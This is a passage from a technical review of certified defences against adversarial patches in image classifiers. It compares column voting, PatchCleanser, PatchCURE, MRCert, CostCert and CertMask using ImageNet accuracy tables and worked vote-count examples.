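Neither defence offers this guarantee alone. A recovery defence gives no warning when a patch defeats it on an uncertified picture, and ordinary detection lets an attacker block the answer by triggering false alarms. The stronger guarantee covers only pictures that both defences certify. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the voting half certifies 41.2% of ImageNet pictures against 32-pixel patches, so the guarantee can cover at most that share.

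### Pictures that already contain a patch

Certified accuracy is measured on clean test pictures, but in a running system it is unknown whether a picture is clean. In 2023, Yatsura and colleagues proposed certifying the received picture itself, in work that adapted derandomized smoothing to semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel.

A voting defence needs no new test for this, because a certificate on the received picture also covers the clean one. However, an attacked picture is guaranteed to pass only if the clean picture's lead was more than 4Δ votes, because the attack can reduce that lead by up to 2Δ and what remains must still exceed 2Δ.

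Yatsura and colleagues measured what they call round-trip certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right and for which every patched version also gets a certificate. The condition is the same as for an ordinary certificate against two patches.

With 19-pixel strips and 16-pixel patches, Δ is 34, and the clean lead must exceed 136 of the 224 votes. For 32-pixel patches it must exceed 200, which takes at least 213 votes if all the others go to one rival. For 38-pixel patches it must exceed 224, which is impossible even with a unanimous vote.

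Wider strips raise the required lead. Against 32-pixel patches, 25-pixel strips give Δ = 56, so the lead would have to exceed 224 votes and no picture could qualify. These wider strips improve clean accuracy and lose few ordinary certificates, but they rule out round-trip certificates at this patch size. Narrower strips would lower the requirement (with 12-pixel strips, a lead of more than 172 votes is enough), but the network would classify fewer of them correctly.

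### MRCert

Masking defences have the opposite problem. In PatchCleanser, an ordinary classifier labels copies of the picture with two masks applied, and the defence certifies the picture only if every copy gets the same class as the unmasked picture. Suppose a clean picture passes this test as a cat, but a patch makes the classifier label the unmasked picture a dog. The classifier still labels the copy a cat when a mask covers the patch, so the attacked picture fails the test. PatchCleanser can recover "cat" but can never certify it for this picture.

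Zhou and colleagues designed MRCert to remove this limitation. It finds an answer in four steps:

1. If every copy with two masks gets the same class as the unmasked picture, MRCert returns that class.
2. Otherwise it looks for one mask such that the copy hidden by it keeps its class under any two further masks, and returns that class.
3. If there is no such mask, it repeats the search with pairs of masks, again adding any two further ones.
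4. If this also fails, it returns the ordinary answer of f.

The second step is meant for pictures with one patch. Once a mask hides the patch, the copy behaves like a clean picture, and further masks should not change the predicted class. The step adds two more masks in case the first misses the patch. A wrong class would then have to persist under every further pair of masks, including pairs that cover the patch.

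The certificate adds one mask to each test to allow for a further patch in addition to anything already in the picture. For an answer from the first step, all copies with three masks must agree. An answer from the second step must survive three further masks instead of two. MRCert doesn't certify answers from the last two steps. A round-trip guarantee requires all copies of the clean picture with four masks to get the right class.

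Zhou and colleagues compared MRCert with PatchCURE (2024), a faster masking defence from the PatchCleanser team, and with the voting half of CrossCert, using 19-pixel strips. MRCert and PatchCURE shared one network, ViT-SRF, whose early layers process only small regions. All three defences started from masked-autoencoder weights. The table gives percentages of ImageNet validation images.

| Defence | Patch side | Clean | Certified | Round-trip certified |
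|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column voting | 16 | 71.4 | 50.9 | 30.5 |
| PatchCURE | 16 | 81.6 | 63.5 | impossible |
| MRCert | 16 | 81.3 | 57.8 | 38.7 |
| Column voting | 32 | 71.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 |
| PatchCURE | 32 | 81.4 | 53.4 | impossible |
| MRCert | 32 | 81.3 | 39.5 | 15.6 |

The voting defence loses 70% of its certificates at 32 pixels when they have to survive an attack. MRCert keeps somewhat more, but its main advantage is higher clean accuracy. It misclassifies 18.7% of clean pictures, compared with 28.6% for voting. This also matters for trust in the certified answers, because a wrong answer can be certified too.

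The lead over voting in round-trip accuracy is less certain. On CIFAR-10 with 32-pixel patches (measured after enlarging the images to 224 pixels), voting scored slightly higher, 28.6% to 28.2%. Zhou and colleagues also tested only one strip width, which they took from the 2021 work on ordinary certificates.

In a separate test, they attacked 500 random ImageNet pictures with optimised patches. The attack had full access to the network but not to the recovery procedure built on it. With 16-pixel patches, the network alone classified 14.6% of the pictures correctly. MRCert returned a correct and certified answer for 35.1% of the pictures the network got wrong. PatchCURE did so for none, as the theory requires. With 32-pixel patches, the network alone classified none correctly. PatchCURE recovered more answers than MRCert, 62.2% against 49.0%, but MRCert certified 24.8% and PatchCURE certified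 none. They didn't attack the voting defence.

### Keeping the true class among the top k

Some systems show the user several answers, such as the five most likely products for a photograph. For these systems, it may be enough to guarantee that the true class stays among the top k. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CostCert, a certificate of this kind for column voting.

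Earlier methods compared the true class with each rival separately, each time assuming that every strip the patch touched would vote for that rival. This counts the same votes repeatedly, which on ImageNet amounts to giving the attacker up to 999Δ votes when the patch controls at most Δ.

CostCert instead works out what it would cost to push the true class out of the top k. For each patch position, it discards the votes of every strip that the patch touches. Let a_c be the number of votes left for the true class c, and a_d the number left for a rival d. Let n be the number of classes, including c itself, that have at least a_c votes. The attacker must then raise another k − n + 1 classes to a tie with c, and the cheapest choice is the set S of those closest behind it. The cost is

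C = Σ (a_c − a_d), summed over the classes d in S.

If C exceeds Δ at every patch position, the true class stays in the top k.

For example, suppose Δ = 50 and, at some position, the true class keeps 70 votes while its two closest rivals keep 40 and 35. Either rival could overtake it with the attacker's 50 votes, so the pairwise method cannot guarantee a place in the top two. But raising both rivals to a tie would take 30 + 35 = 65 votes, more than the attacker has, so the true class must stay in the top two.

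Zhou and colleagues tested a ViT-B/16 with 19-pixel strips. The table gives ImageNet results for 2% patches, as percentages. The PatchGuard column shows the pairwise method combined with PatchGuard's masking of suspicious votes. Adding this masking lowers clean accuracy by up to 2.6 points.

| k | Clean accuracy | Certified, pairwise | Certified, PatchGuard | Certified, CostCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
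| 1 | 70.3 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 41.0 |
| 2 | 80.2 | 47.2 | 52.5 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 84.2 | 49.8 | 57.1 | 59.4 |
| 5 | 87.7 | 52.1 | 62.2 | 66.4 |

For top-1 predictions, CostCert reduces to the pairwise method. Its advantage grows with k and patch size. A 96-pixel patch can touch 114 of the 224 strips, which is too many for any top-1 certificate. But if the other 110 strips all vote for the true class, an attacker would need 220 votes to push it out of the top two. At this patch size, CostCert certified between 29.9% and 57.3% of images across three datasets for k = 5 and k = 10, while both older methods certified none.

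Zhou and colleagues argue that PatchCleanser cannot give such guarantees because its proof requires every masked copy to agree on one class, whereas a vote ranks all the classes.

### Column voting beside the masking defences

Masking defences are now much more accurate when a single answer is required. The table compares results on ImageNet against patches covering 2% of the image (32 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image). The PatchCleanser figures come from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

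| Defence | Base classifier | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ViT, 2021, b = 19 | ViT-B/16 (DeiT) | 69.3 | 38.3 |
| ViP, b = 19 | ViT-B/16 (masked autoencoder) | 70.8 | 41.4 |
| ECViT-B, b = 37 | ViT-B/16 | 78.6 | 41.7 |
| Column voting with PatchGuard's masking, b = 19 | ViT-B/16 | 68.9 | 43.5 |
| PatchCURE | ViT-SRF | 81.4 | 53.4 |
| PatchCleanser | ViT-B/16 | 83.9 | 62.1 |

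PatchCleanser certifies almost 19 points more than the best of the voting defences, and its clean accuracy is within a point of the undefended network's 84.8%. A masking defence trained with a better method, MSGreedyCutout, certifies 64.9%. Masking probably does better than voting because each copy shows more of the picture. Two 64-pixel masks hide at most a sixth of it, whereas a 19-pixel strip shows only a twelfth. A single wrong copy prevents the certificate in masking, but the network is rarely wrong when it sees this much of the picture.

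Voting still certifies faster. At the speed measured in 2021, a smoothed ViT-B would take about 26 minutes on an A100 to classify and certify all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Zhou and colleagues report 34 hours for MRCert on a single RTX 3090, and quote 38 to 40 hours for PatchCleanser and 41 for CrossCert. The difference in hardware probably explains only a small part of this 80-fold gap. They don't time PatchCURE, which was designed to reduce certification time.

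The gap in computation largely disappears if the user wants a prediction without a certificate, because only the certificate requires the 630 pairs of masks. To make a prediction, PatchCleanser first classifies copies of the image with one mask each and stops if all the labels agree. With 36 masks, this takes about as much computation as 36 ordinary passes, compared with 34 for all the column votes of a smoothed ViT-B.

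CertMask appears to be better still. Lyu and colleagues report 84.5% clean and 75.5% certified accuracy with a ViT-B/16. CertMask uses a single round of masks, arranged so that at least six cover any patch. If the predictions for the masked copies of an image differ, it returns a class predicted exactly six times if there is one, and the majority class otherwise.

Their theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that this rule then returns the right class, and a simple case suggests that it may not. Their formula requires 1,176 copies for a 32-pixel patch and 48-pixel masks. Suppose the six copies that hide the patch and one other copy vote for the true class, and the remaining 1,169 vote for the attacker's class. The true class then has seven votes instead of six, and the majority rule returns the attacker's class.

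The certified figure also looks more like a detection result. It is 9.0 points below clean accuracy, close to ViP's 9.1-point gap for detection at this patch size. Agreement among all the singly masked copies is enough to prove detection, but PatchCleanser needs pairs of masks to prove recovery.

Without a proof for the voting rule, CertMask's 75.5% should not count as certified recovery. Its claim to be faster is also doubtful. Lyu and colleagues argue that its computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's grows with the square of that number, but they give no running times. CertMask's many small masks produce 1,176 copies that are nearly complete pictures, so processing them takes roughly 35 times as much computation as a smoothed ViT-B's column votes, and more than PatchCleanser with 36 masks.
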